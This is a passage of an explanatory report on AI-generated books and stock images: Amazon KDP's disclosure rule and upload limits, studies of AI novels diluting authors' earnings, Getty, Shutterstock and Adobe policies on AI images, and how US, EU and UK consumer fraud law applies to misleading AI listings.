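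Such practical subjects are among those growing fastest. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of work by Reimers and Waldfogel, reports that monthly e-book releases on Amazon have grown more than fivefold in travel and in sports and outdoors. Rogelberg cites a count of religion books by Originality.AI, a company that sells detection software, which flagged 63% of more than 2,000 published on Amazon over twelve months as likely AI-written.

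### Unchanged wording, falling upload limits

The rule appears not to have changed since 2023. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares 94 archived copies of the guidelines, going back to 20 September 2023, with the live page in late November 2026. The section on AI is the same in all of them. An article in a newsletter for independent authors claimed that month that Amazon had tightened its AI rules during 2026, but it did not link to any Amazon page. Entangled Text sells AI writing tools, so it has an interest in telling authors that the rules have not become stricter. However, its comparison is easy to repeat, and it matches the definitions that other writers quoted in 2023 and in 2026. Amazon could still have changed how hard it looks for violations.

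Amazon has changed the number of books an author may upload. Reports give conflicting figures because several repeat the oldest one. Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles* reported that figure in September 2023, when Amazon lowered its existing limit to three new titles a day. Amazon said it had not seen a spike in publishing and was acting "to help protect against abuse." It expected the limit to affect very few publishers and let those affected ask for an exception. Rogelberg still gave the limit as three a day on 14 September 2026.

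By then the figure was apparently out of date. Holloway (2026) reports in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* that Amazon introduced a limit of ten titles in 2025 and cut it to two new titles per format per week from 21 September 2026. An author can now publish two e-books, two paperbacks and two hardcovers in a week. The count resets at midnight UTC on Sunday, and the limit doesn't affect books already on sale. The headline of *KDPでの出版が週2点までに制限など* (2026), from the Japanese publishing news site HON.jp News Blog, gives the same limit. Amazon's general help pages don't confirm the figure. For example, *What file formats are supported for eBook manuscripts?* says only that a limit exists and that authors who regularly create many titles can ask for an exception.

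A limit of three e-books a day would allow about 1,095 a year, while two a week allows 104. Hart reportedly released her 200-odd novels in one year under 21 pen names. If the limit covers all of a person's pen names, she would now need almost two years to release that many, unless Amazon made an exception. The change would not affect someone who publishes a novel every two weeks with a model's help.

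Amazon can enforce the limit without knowing how a book was written, but this also means that it affects some people it isn't aimed at. A novelist who has regained the rights to thirty out-of-print books now needs fifteen weeks to put them all on sale as e-books. Amazon's announcement, as Holloway quotes it, gave the purpose as "a positive publishing experience for all authors" and didn't mention AI, though he has no doubt that AI is the reason. He compares the limit, which mostly slows books down, with the policy of Rakuten Kobo, a rival e-book store that refuses books outright. Kobo's Michael Tamblyn said it had turned down 45% of the titles that people tried to upload.

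### What the flood did to authors' earnings

While Amazon kept authors' answers private, AI text became common in the genres that self-published authors depend on. The most detailed measurements come from Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose study of 14,419 novels appeared in July 2026. They asked whether books with AI text "dilute" the market, meaning that cheap new titles arrive faster than readers' spending grows and leave less for each book. Courts weighing whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books have begun to consider the same question.

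The researchers started from self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped titles whose Amazon sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million, which removed books that hardly anyone bought. They drew a random sample of 15,000 from the rest, in rough proportion to each genre's share of releases and without looking at the contents, then dropped some that lacked usable sales data. They got the full texts by buying the books, borrowing them from libraries or asking the authors. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026.

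The researchers split each novel into chapters and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides text into short passages and labels each one. A novel's score is the percentage of its passages that Pangram did not label "Human Written." A score of zero means no AI text, a score up to 25% means light AI text, and a higher score means substantial AI text.

| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
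|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These shares cover each book's launch, defined as any pre-orders plus the first 90 days on sale. They imply that a novel with no detected AI text earned on average about twice as much as one with substantial AI text. The gap also appears at cutoffs other than 25%. With a cutoff of 10%, the AI group makes up 24.9% of books and 15.2% of revenue. With a cutoff of 50%, it makes up 15.0% of books and 7.1% of revenue, so the novels with the most AI text earned the least on average.

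Those averages cover more than three years, during which novels with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about a fifth of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. The researchers also built a weekly top 25 for each genre from the books in their sample, unlike Amazon's own bestseller lists, which include other books. Among novels newly entering the researchers' lists, the share with substantial AI text rose from near zero to 31%. Human work still dominates near the very top, where novels with substantial AI text made up 10% of the best-selling 5%.

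Of the 385 author names that kept publishing such books after their first, the busiest quarter produced 60.5% of the later books, and 287 names increased their monthly output. Most published far fewer than the 104 e-books a year that Amazon now allows, though the most prolific reached dozens. Eight titles under the top-earning name brought in $1.7 million before Amazon took its share. One person can use several names, so the real concentration is probably higher.

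The paper's most quoted figures need some care because its sample contains nothing published before January 2023 and so starts with very few titles. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 8.9 times what it had been three years earlier, but 19.2 times as many books shared it. Over the same three years the sample's stock of released titles became 38.3 times as large, but it would have grown thirteenfold even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter. Revenue per selling book would also have fallen somewhat in a steady market, since every book in the first quarter was new and most books sell best when they are new.

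Comparing launches avoids both problems, because each novel gets the same 90 days. Measured this way, revenue per book rose in 2024 and then fell. In six of eight genre groups, it was lower for novels released in 2025 than for those released in 2023. Among novels with no detected AI text, it was lower in seven of the eight. This last result is the stronger evidence of dilution, because adding weak AI books to the pool can't by itself lower the average for the others.

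The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where novels without AI text earned 35% more per launch in 2025 than in 2023. AI text reached that group last and least, which the researchers take as a sign that AI explains the falls elsewhere. They may be right, but there are only eight genre groups, and fantasy could have had a good year for its own reasons. The researchers also found that novels without AI text held about 88% of top-25 places where AI books were rarest in a genre's catalogue and about 63% where they were most common. Some of that gap is to be expected, because a larger group of books will take more places even by chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the comparisons observational. Nobody controlled which genres AI books entered, so changes in taste or price could also have played a part.

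Losses were heavier in genres where more titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription for borrowing e-books. In those genres, the lead in sales share that novels without AI text held over novels with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller. This may be because subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author. The sales data don't separate borrowed books from bought ones, so this explanation can't be tested directly with them.

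Amazon makes authors responsible for checking their books for copyright problems. The researchers also looked for phrases of five or more words that occur in at most five books indexed by Google and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. These phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, 37.7% in the top 50 without any, and 19.1% in novels that had won or been shortlisted for major literary prizes. The overlap doesn't prove that anyone copied a particular book, and an author would have no practical way of spotting it.

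### What the detector can't say about Amazon's rule

None of the 14,419 books in this study carries a notice about AI, but this does not show how many authors ignore Amazon's rule, because their answers to Amazon are private. Amazon could answer much of that question without labeling any books, by publishing the percentage of new titles whose authors report AI-generated text.

The 25% line also doesn't match Amazon's definitions, because the study's score doesn't separate AI-generated scenes, which authors must report, from AI-polished prose, which they don't have to report. The score excludes AI-generated covers, which authors must also report.

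Pangram's developers report a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a false-negative rate of 0.14% in their own tests, and detectors make both kinds of mistake in ordinary use. A single wrongly flagged passage moves a novel from "none" to "light", while a wrong score above 25% would require errors throughout the book.

### What readers got out of it

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied harm to authors, but say readers may have gained from more variety and lower prices. Reimers and Waldfogel tried to measure that gain using a sample of more than 330,000 titles, weighted to represent the about ten million e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases rose from roughly 100,000 before ChatGPT's release to over 300,000 in late 2025.

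Reimers and Waldfogel also ran Pangram on more than 50,000 randomly chosen titles. Detected AI use was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30% of new books in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. These later figures are far above the 20% in the genre-fiction study, but they are compatible with it because the two studies counted different books. Reimers and Waldfogel counted books with any detected AI in every e-book category, including the many books that nobody buys. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted only novels above the 25% threshold, over the whole period, and excluded books with almost no sales. They also had the full texts, while Reimers and Waldfogel relied on previews of about 1,000 words.

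Reimers and Waldfogel, like Chakrabarty and colleagues, found that books with AI text sold worse on average. In their data, such books also drew fewer ratings and got lower star ratings, though the gap in readership narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Most of the gap arises because inexperienced writers, and writers whose earlier books had few readers, were more likely to adopt AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, with and without AI, just over a third of the difference remained.

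Even weak books can help readers, because nobody knows in advance which ones will find an audience. Economists measure the benefit as consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. In the simplest version of the model Reimers and Waldfogel use, each book has an average appeal δ, and surplus grows with ln(1 + Σe^δ), where the sum covers all the books on offer. Because of the logarithm, adding many unappealing books raises surplus only slightly. For example, using invented numbers, if that sum is 100 for existing books and a thousand new ones add 0.01 each, surplus rises by about 2%.

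Reimers and Waldfogel estimated in May 2026 that AI books had raised consumer surplus by less than 1% in 2023, over 3% in 2024 and about 7% in 2025. They used a fuller version of the model, which lets similar books compete more closely. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), the latest version of the paper, describes the gain only as modest. They also replaced "quality" with "usage" in the title, which is fair, since they measure how many people read and rate a book.

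They found no sign that AI had driven out established authors up to 2025. Writers who were publishing before these models arrived released more books afterwards, and their output without AI held steady. This is consistent with the fall in earnings, because an author can keep publishing while each book brings in less.

The estimate of readers' gains is based on what they chose to read, but they chose without knowing which books contained AI text. Amazon could have told them which books' authors had reported it. If some readers would have avoided those books had they known, the true gain was smaller than the model's estimate.

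## Stock image sites that ban, label or sell AI images

Unlike a Kindle reader buying a novel for herself, customers of stock image sites show the pictures they license to people who have never visited the site. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), a study of one large stock site, gives the example of a journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car for an article about high petrol prices. If the site misleads the journalist about the picture, she may pass the mistake on to her readers.

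A newspaper's picture buyer also takes on risks that a reader of romances doesn't. If the seller had no right to the picture, the copyright owner can sue the newspaper. If the picture shows a recognisable woman at a petrol pump, the newspaper needs her consent, which photographers record in a signed model release. A news editor may also need to know whether the scene happened. This hardly matters for a story about petrol prices, since photographers often stage such scenes with models, but it matters a great deal for a picture of a bombed street. Goldberg and Lam think buyers use stock sites mainly for their reputable sourcing and copyright, which buyers don't get when they generate their own pictures.

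### Three rules for contributors

Stock sites call the photographers and illustrators who upload to them contributors. Three of the biggest companies treat contributors' AI work differently.

| | Getty Images and iStock | Shutterstock | Adobe Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated uploads | Refused | Refused | Accepted if the contributor marks them |
| AI-generated images on sale | None, if contributors obey | Images that customers make with Shutterstock's own generator | Images that contributors have marked |
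| Buyer's means of avoiding them | The ban itself | The ban, which doesn't cover the generator's images | A label and a search filter |
| Response to a breach | Refuses the file | Rejects the file | Removes the file or closes the account |

Getty Images, which also owns the stock site iStock, banned AI-generated images in September 2022. It cited "open questions" and "unaddressed rights issues" about the material behind AI generators, according to Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*. PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* (2023) reports that Getty restated the ban a year later and named Adobe's generator, Firefly. Adobe says it trained the first commercial version of Firefly on Adobe Stock pictures, openly licensed content and works whose copyright had expired. Getty's concern about rights is weaker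 for a model like that, but banning every generator means Getty doesn't have to work out which one a contributor used.

Getty Images currently accepts "limited Retouching" with AI tools but refuses files that contributors created or modified with generative models. When the ban was new, Creative Bloq reported that Getty was relying on users to flag offending images and was working on an automatic filter with the coalition behind C2PA, the main standard for signed metadata.

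Getty's rule applies to what contributors upload. Juniper points out in *“Always AI-free” says iStock* (2026) that iStock promises a human-made library but encourages customers to use AI to remove backgrounds and change what is in the photographs. An advertiser can therefore license an AI-free picture, edit it with AI and publish the result.

Shutterstock explains its ban in an FAQ last updated in April 2024. It requires contributors to prove they own what they upload, and it argues that no individual can own an AI-generated image, because the model draws on many artists' work. It also can't tell which model made most AI images, so it can't make sure the artists behind them were paid. Pond5, a sister site, refuses AI uploads for the same reasons.

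Shutterstock nevertheless sells its own image generator, which it built with OpenAI and LG on pictures licensed from its library. Through a Contributor Fund, it pays contributors whose work was in the training data. The customer who requests an image can download it, and Shutterstock also adds it to the library for other customers to license. The argument about payment still holds, since Shutterstock knows where its own model's training pictures came from, but the argument about ownership doesn't. If nobody can own a picture made with Midjourney, a popular image generator, it is hard to see who owns one made with Shutterstock's tool. Shutterstock's ban mainly protects artists' payments, and it helps a buyer who wants only photographs less than Getty's ban does. The FAQ doesn't explain how other customers can recognise the generated images.

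Adobe (2022) announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI-generated illustrations, saying that the tools could help contributors and that customers should get clear labelling. Under Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, updated in June 2026, contributors must tick a box for everything they make with generative AI and another to certify that any people or property shown are fictional. If a picture is based on a real person, they need that person's release. Buyers see a label and can exclude AI images from their searches.

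Adobe requires contributors who edit a real photograph with AI to mark it only if the tool added or changed the main subject, for example by inserting a person or recolouring a car. They don't have to mark it if AI extended the background or removed distracting people. A buyer who filters out AI images can therefore receive a photograph with a partly invented landscape, even if the contributor followed the rule. Getty's wording appears to exclude such a picture.

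Buyers also want to know who will pay if someone sues over a picture. A promise to pay is called an indemnity. Shutterstock offers customers who use its generator "protections and coverage" under its licences. Adobe makes contributors guarantee that they hold all the necessary rights to what they submit, but they make that guarantee to Adobe, so a publisher still depends on the terms of its own licence. Getty's ban makes a lawsuit over AI training data less likely but does not commit Getty to paying if there is one.

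Getty ended its $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock around 1 July 2026, although US antitrust authorities had cleared it, according to Dina (2026), in *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions*. The deal could have gone ahead if Shutterstock had sold its editorial business, according to *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026), from Britain's competition regulator, the CMA. The companies' AI rules don't appear to have changed with the deal. Shutterstock's FAQ is older than the merger plan, and Getty's ban is essentially the one it announced in 2022.

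### War pictures that nobody took

In autumn 2023, soon after war broke out between Israel and Hamas, the Australian news site Crikey searched Adobe Stock for "Palestine." The top result was a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a missile attack on a city. Other AI-generated results showed protests and children running from explosions. A handful of small news outlets, blogs and newsletters had published the missile picture without telling readers that AI had made it.

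TechSpot's *AI-generated images from Israel-Hamas conflict sold on Adobe Stock* reports that a search of the site for "Israel-Palestine conflict" returned almost 1,000 results, and most of those on the first few pages were AI-generated. Contributors could earn between 33 cents and $26.40 per download.

The missile picture's title was "Conflict between Israel and Palestine generative AI," so any editor who read it could have known the picture was AI-generated. But Kirschner (2023), in *Adobe is selling AI-generated images of the Israel-Hamas war*, found that some other pictures carried the notice only in the fine print. Two changes Adobe made earlier that year had made this more likely. In June, it stopped requiring contributors to put "generative AI" in titles and keywords, because the site by then had a label and a filter (*Update to metadata requirements for generative AI content*, 2023).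 In July, it began letting them submit photorealistic AI images as photographs, having previously accepted AI work only as illustrations (*Two updates for submitting generative AI content*, 2023).

Adobe labeled the images on its own website, but readers of the small news sites would see the notice only if an editor copied it into a caption. Several editors didn't, whether through carelessness or because a real-looking picture suited them. Signed metadata is meant to attach the notice to the file itself, and EU law now requires some of the people who publish such images to disclose that they are AI-generated.

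Adobe has since barred contributors from using prompts, titles or keywords that imply an AI image shows an actual newsworthy event. It also bars AI images from its Illustrative Editorial collection. An editor who searches for a war should now find far fewer invented scenes of it. But the rule on contributors mostly concerns the words attached to a picture, so a contributor can still submit a photorealistic ruined street titled "destroyed city at dusk," and an editor can still caption it "Gaza."

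Adobe has been slow to act on some complaints. Its rules already banned prompts containing other artists' names when the estate of the landscape photographer Ansel Adams publicly condemned AI imitations of his work on Adobe Stock. Adobe then removed the images and thanked the estate for flagging them. The estate replied that it had been writing to Adobe privately since August 2023, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In September 2024, Adobe promised to moderate the use of artists' names more closely and make it easier to flag content (Adobe, 2024).

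### AI images that nobody marked

Buyers who try to avoid AI pictures on Adobe Stock complain that many are unmarked. In a post on Adobe's user forum, *Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use*, Al Yonder (2025) describes working on an environmental documentary series that could not use any AI-generated material. At least three of ten video previews downloaded for the series turned out on closer inspection to be AI-generated, and they nearly reached the final cut.

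A volunteer on the forum answered that Adobe checks every file and blocks contributors who repeatedly get AI work past those checks. Another buyer complained in February 2026 that the form for reporting a file had only two categories, people's names and intellectual property. The Adams estate could use either, but neither covers a film editor's complaint about unmarked AI footage.

The checks also flag work made without AI. In *Rejected content* (2025), a contributor to the same forum describes drawing ribbon banners in Krita, a painting program, and having Adobe reject them as unmarked AI images. The suggested remedy was to resubmit the drawings with a release stating that no AI generator was involved, though someone who had used a generator could send the same statement.

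These complaints come from a few people and don't show how common mislabelling is. But the filter gives contributors a reason to lie, because buyers who use it don't see pictures marked as AI-generated in their search results.

### Nearly half the library

*Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (PetaPixel, 2025) reports counts by Robert Kneschke, a photographer who blogs about the stock business. He counted 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023, or 2.5% of the library, and 313 million by April 2025, or almost 48%. He also counted 342 million other images in 2025, which implies that the rest of the library had grown by only about 10 million in two years. Adobe disputed the percentage, but the statement PetaPixel quotes gives no alternative figure.

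The share seems to have levelled off afterwards. In *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a forum thread from that October, a volunteer said that AI made up about 48% of all assets and that excluding it still left more than 434 million. That total is far above Kneschke's 342 million, probably because it includes videos and other files. The volunteer gives no method, but anyone can compare the number of search results with and without the filter.

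Figures based on the filter depend on contributors labeling their AI images honestly. The filter counts unlabeled AI images as human work, so the true AI share is probably higher. The figures also measure what is on sale, which may differ considerably from what buyers choose.

The growth in AI images hurt contributors who had never used a generator. Adobe accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in January and February 2025. Waiting times for new pictures rose from a few days to over two months at their worst, and many photographers reported mass rejections. One said that Adobe had gone from accepting 95% of their pictures to 20% or less, and that it always rejected them because it already had similar ones. In May 2025 Adobe introduced upload limits based partly on each contributor's past acceptance rate and sales. These limits favour contributors with a good record, unlike Amazon's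 limit on new books, which is the same for every author.

### What happened to human contributors

Goldberg and Lam studied a stock site that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022. They don't name the site, but the date, the labelling rule and the 33% royalty all match Adobe Stock. Their main difficulty was separating the effect of AI images from other changes affecting the stock business at the time, such as changes in advertising budgets.

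The researchers used an exception in the site's rules to estimate the effect of admitting AI images. The site didn't allow AI in editorial pictures, including any that show real brands. The researchers collected almost 3.3 million images under 1,841 search keywords, of which 395 were brand names such as Starbucks. They measured how much uploads and sales changed under ordinary keywords after December 2022, then subtracted the change under brand keywords. As a made-up example, if monthly uploads rose by 100 under ordinary keywords and by 20 under brand keywords, they would attribute 80 to the admission of AI.

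Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the latest estimates.

| Measure | All images | Images made without generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

In the 2025 version of the paper, total sales rose by 39% and the number of artists working without AI fell by 23%. The quality of non-AI images rose slightly, and the researchers infer from this that weaker artists left. They measured quality by using a model trained on earlier sales to predict how likely an image would have been to sell before AI arrived. Sales of non-AI images fell by almost the same proportion as the number of artists making them, which suggests that sales per remaining artist held roughly steady and that the artists who left bore most of the loss.

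The comparison may overstate the damage under other keywords, because photographers who lost customers to AI could have switched to editorial pictures and raised the numbers under brand keywords. The measure of sales is also rough, because the researchers could see only whether an image had sold by certain dates.

In the 2025 version, human work fared better under keywords that mostly return pictures of people. Goldberg and Lam link this to model releases, which are harder to provide for a generated face. If the site is Adobe Stock, that explanation is doubtful, because since July 2023 contributors have only had to tick a box for a fictional person. Buyers may instead have disliked the generated people, which at the time often had the wrong number of fingers.

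According to Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win*, Goldberg and Lam conclude that buyers gained and that the findings don't support a ban on AI work. They are more cautious about the future, because generators learn from human pictures and fewer people may keep making them. Their newer results also weaken the claim that AI brings variety. In 2025 they reported that variety had risen by 28% to 35%, but in 2026 Goldberg describes AI images as heavily concentrated in similar types of picture, while artists working without AI have moved into niches.

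Artists may also react to what a site's AI policy implies about them. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* summarises a study of two visual arts platforms, one of which launched an AI image generator while the other banned AI art. Creators became less active on the platform with the generator and more active on the one with the ban. They worried most about being replaced, low-quality work and copyright. The summary doesn't name the platforms or give the size of either effect.

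Upload rules don't protect contributors when customers stop licensing pictures altogether. Pieter12, a photography forum member, quotes Adobe's David Wadhwani as telling investors in 2026 that "our traditional stock business saw a steeper decline than we expected." One buyer who gave up a trial of Adobe Stock wrote on Adobe's forum that anyone who wanted AI images could make them without paying Adobe $30 a month.

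### Whether to ban or to label

A ban is most useful to people who see the picture after it has left the site. If a news editor takes every picture from a library with no AI images, her readers are protected even when she forgets the caption, because the pictures need no AI label. The documentary maker would also not have had to inspect ten clips for signs of AI. However, a ban depends on the company's checks. Getty has to catch contributors who lie, just as Adobe does, and an editor who trusts the library may look less carefully at what she downloads.

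The case for labelling is that some buyers don't need the scene to be real. An advertiser who wants a picture of a cheerful family at breakfast loses nothing if the family doesn't exist. The 82% rise in sales suggests that many customers wanted pictures the site hadn't offered. Labelling also lets honest contributors sell AI work openly. The advertiser's audience won't see the label unless the advertiser repeats it, but a breakfast picture is unlikely to mislead anyone about an event.

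Adobe accepts AI images in its general library if they are marked as AI, but bars them from Illustrative Editorial. This suits buyers' needs better than a single rule for the whole site would. However, news editors can also license images from the general library, including AI images that contributors didn't mark.

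## Consumer fraud law and the cases brought so far

The law already forbade sellers to deceive buyers when Etsy, Amazon and the stock sites wrote their AI rules. On one view, that law is enough, since a seller who calls a generated picture a painting is lying to the buyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes roughly this position. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended a case from 2024, the FTC wrote that people who use AI to break the law, or who lie about what their AI can do, should be held accountable. It refused to treat an AI tool as illegal just because a customer might misuse it.

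Consumer fraud law applies in every store, including those with no AI policy. It doesn't require authors to fill in a form about their use of AI, or anyone to decide whether a rewritten chapter is AI-generated or AI-assisted. Congress banned deceptive practices in 1938, and the ban has since covered television ads and websites. But enforcement is unlikely over a $4 download, because someone has to find the seller, prove the deception and decide that the case is worth the cost.

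### The tests for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 policy statement that the FTC still uses, a statement, omission or other conduct is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect the decision to buy. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone. It judges the overall impression an ad creates, including its pictures, so an ad with a false photograph may be deceptive even if its small print is accurate.

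The FTC presumes that express claims are material, without needing evidence, because sellers seldom make claims that buyers don't care about. It presumes the same of claims about health, safety, cost or how well a product works.

Unfairness is a separate ground for liability. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

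The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from misleading buyers about a product's main characteristics, which include its method of manufacture. Under a separate rule, a trader misleads by omission if they leave out, hide or obscure material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and if this is likely to change the decision. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the directive also binds traders outside the EU who target consumers inside it.

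The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the rules on misleading statements and omissions. Its new obligations cover matters such as manipulative interfaces, influencers, personalized advertising and spending in games (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission could fine traders up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements widespread across the EU. National authorities that act together on cross-border cases would keep their current powers, under which the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions.

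In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced older regulations on 6 April 2025. Its wording on omissions resembles the EU's, but it made two relevant changes. First, the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide for itself that a trader has broken consumer law and impose a fine of up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without first going to court. Second, a listing that quotes a price must include certain basic facts, such as the product's main characteristics and the trader's identity and address. Leaving one out is unlawful even if nobody can show that it would have changed a buyer's mind.

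Neither the EU's nor Britain's list of required facts mentions AI, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether being made by an image generator is one of a poster's main characteristics.

### Three misleading listings

If a seller lists a canvas print of an AI-generated fox as "hand-painted," the FTC would presume that the claim matters to buyers because it is express. In the EU it would be a false statement about the method of manufacture. A case would still need proof that nobody painted the fox. A magnifying glass may be enough, because an inkjet print shows dots where a painting shows brushwork. A digital file is harder to judge. An illustrator who draws with a stylus could honestly call her work hand-painted, so the case might depend on whether the seller can produce sketches or layered working files.

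Entrepreneur, a business magazine, describes someone who bought a piece on Etsy as handmade, then learned that it was AI art. The seller cited a no-refund policy and refused to take it back, but a shop's refund policy doesn't make a false description lawful. Which? found the same false claim in listings for factory goods. One Etsy shop advertised all 19 of its items as handmade, although six came from the supermarket chain Asda, and it charged £42.99 for a side table that Asda sold for £22. A regulator could use the same legal argument against that shop and the seller of the fox.

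The Highland cow pattern misleads through its picture, because a buyer would reasonably conclude that the instructions produce that cow, although the text contains nothing as plainly false as "hand-painted." The claim is material because making the cow is the only reason to buy the pattern. Proving it false doesn't require proof that the seller used AI, since an experienced crocheter can follow the steps and photograph the result. The listing is deceptive under Section 5 even if the seller believed the pattern worked. A note saying that the pictures are "for illustration" would do little to change the impression they make.

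The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the British advertising industry's self-regulator, ruled on a similar case involving WiggyDog, a toy dog from UAB CommerceCore, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The video ad showed what appeared to be real or AI-generated puppies instead of the toy. The ASA found the ad misleading because the company had no adequate evidence that the toy looked and behaved like a real dog. The ASA did not need to establish whether the puppies were real or AI-generated.

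A cookbook by an invented expert is a harder case. Pen names are legal and common, and a reader who enjoys a romance by "Coral Hart" hasn't relied on the author's qualifications. But someone with kidney disease who buys a renal diet cookbook may well rely on the claim that "Ethan Neulife" is an experienced author. The FTC would probably presume that claim to be material because it bears on health. It would still have to show that the claim is false, and proving that a person doesn't exist is hard.

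Regulators can get around this problem because advertisers must have evidence for factual claims before making them. The FTC calls this evidence a "reasonable basis," and EU law lets authorities require a trader to prove that a claim is accurate. The publisher of a real but private author could show an inspector the author's diploma in confidence, while a publisher who had invented the author would have no genuine evidence to show. This works only if the publisher responds to the inspector.

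### The seller who says nothing

If a seller lists an AI-generated fox print as "Fox print, A3, matte paper" and doesn't mention AI, every word of the listing is true. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers omissions, but the FTC has long been reluctant to treat silence alone as deception.

The FTC's main precedent on deceptive silence by sellers is a 1984 decision about International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel from the tank when a driver opened the cap. The FTC distinguished half-truths, silence in circumstances where buyers will take it to mean something false, and silence that implies nothing in particular. It called the last a pure omission and did not consider it deceptive, because buyers hold countless mistaken beliefs about products and no seller can correct them all. It held that International Harvester's failure to warn was unfair, because people had been seriously injured,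 but not deceptive.

The fox seller has therefore deceived buyers only if the silence implied that a person made the picture. Whether it did depends partly on the store. Etsy requires sellers to disclose AI use in the description, so a buyer who knows the rule could reasonably take a missing disclosure to mean that the seller used no AI. A Kindle reader can't draw that conclusion, because Amazon asks authors to disclose AI use only to Amazon. The inference is strongest on Adobe Stock when a customer has filtered out AI images, because an unmarked AI picture then appears in results that should contain no AI images.

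A marketplace's disclosure rule can make fraud law more effective if buyers know about the rule. Etsy found that many active buyers can't tell which items involve AI, which suggests that they don't assume an item is human-made just because its listing doesn't mention AI. The seller's words and pictures may be easier to use as evidence than the missing disclosure. If a listing shows an AI-generated print beside a jar of paintbrushes or describes it as "from my studio," a regulator could argue that the listing is a half-truth.

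The case would then depend on materiality. The seller could argue that the buyer saw the fox, liked it, and received exactly that picture at the promised size. The regulator would have to show that learning the picture's origin would probably have changed the buyer's decision, and the evidence on whether buyers care that much is mixed. The FTC can presume that a claim like "hand-painted" is material because the seller chose to make it. If the seller says nothing about origin, there is no claim to presume material, so the regulator may need a survey of buyers. EU law also sets a demanding standard, because the average consumer must need the information rather than merely want it.

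The FTC could instead bring an unfairness claim. Losing a few dollars on a poster is a small injury, but small losses to many people can add up to a substantial one. The seller could argue that buyers who care whether a poster is AI-generated can ask before ordering, but that argument holds only if sellers answer honestly.

Buyers acting on their own also have fewer options when a seller fails to disclose AI use than when the seller lies about it. In Britain, someone who relied on a false statement can cancel the purchase or claim a discount, but that right doesn't extend to omissions. American buyers can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act and have to rely on state consumer laws.

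Legislatures can avoid disputes over whether a seller's silence is deceptive by requiring sellers to state a particular fact. The US Wool Products Labeling Act requires a wool sweater to carry a label giving its fiber content, and a seller who leaves the label off breaks the law regardless of what buyers assumed.

### Sellers nobody can find

Even a buyer or regulator with a strong case needs someone to bring it against. The ASA ruled on a YouTube ad for a chunky "Viking knit" jumper after a customer said the jumper was not knitwear and looked nothing like the picture. It could identify the advertiser only as "person(s) unknown" trading as Charmfay Shop, and the shop didn't respond to its enquiries. The ASA upheld the complaint, but it has no power to fine.

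The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, aims to make online sellers easier to trace. Marketplaces must collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of high-volume sellers, defined as those with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue from new goods over twelve months. If a seller takes in $20,000 a year or more, the marketplace must also give buyers the seller's name and contact details. In 2025 the online marketplace Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle FTC allegations that it had broken the Act.

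Congress wrote the Act to address stolen and counterfeit goods, and it covers only tangible products. Someone who sells only crochet PDFs or digital fox prints isn't covered, whatever their revenue. A person who opens a new shop every few weeks may also stay below the thresholds. States can't freely add to the federal rules. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal court temporarily blocked parts of a California marketplace law, SB 1144, because federal law overrode them.

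The EU's Digital Services Act applies however few sales a trader makes, and it also covers digital goods. Before letting a trader sell to EU consumers, a marketplace must obtain their name, address, identity document, payment details and any company registration number, and make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable. It must then show buyers the trader's name and contact details, so a French customer who buys a useless pattern should be able to see who sold it. The duty doesn't cover private individuals who sell occasionally, and the smallest marketplaces are exempt. Even an accurate address may be of little use to a buyer who has lost €5 to a seller on another continent.

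### Whether the marketplace can be liable

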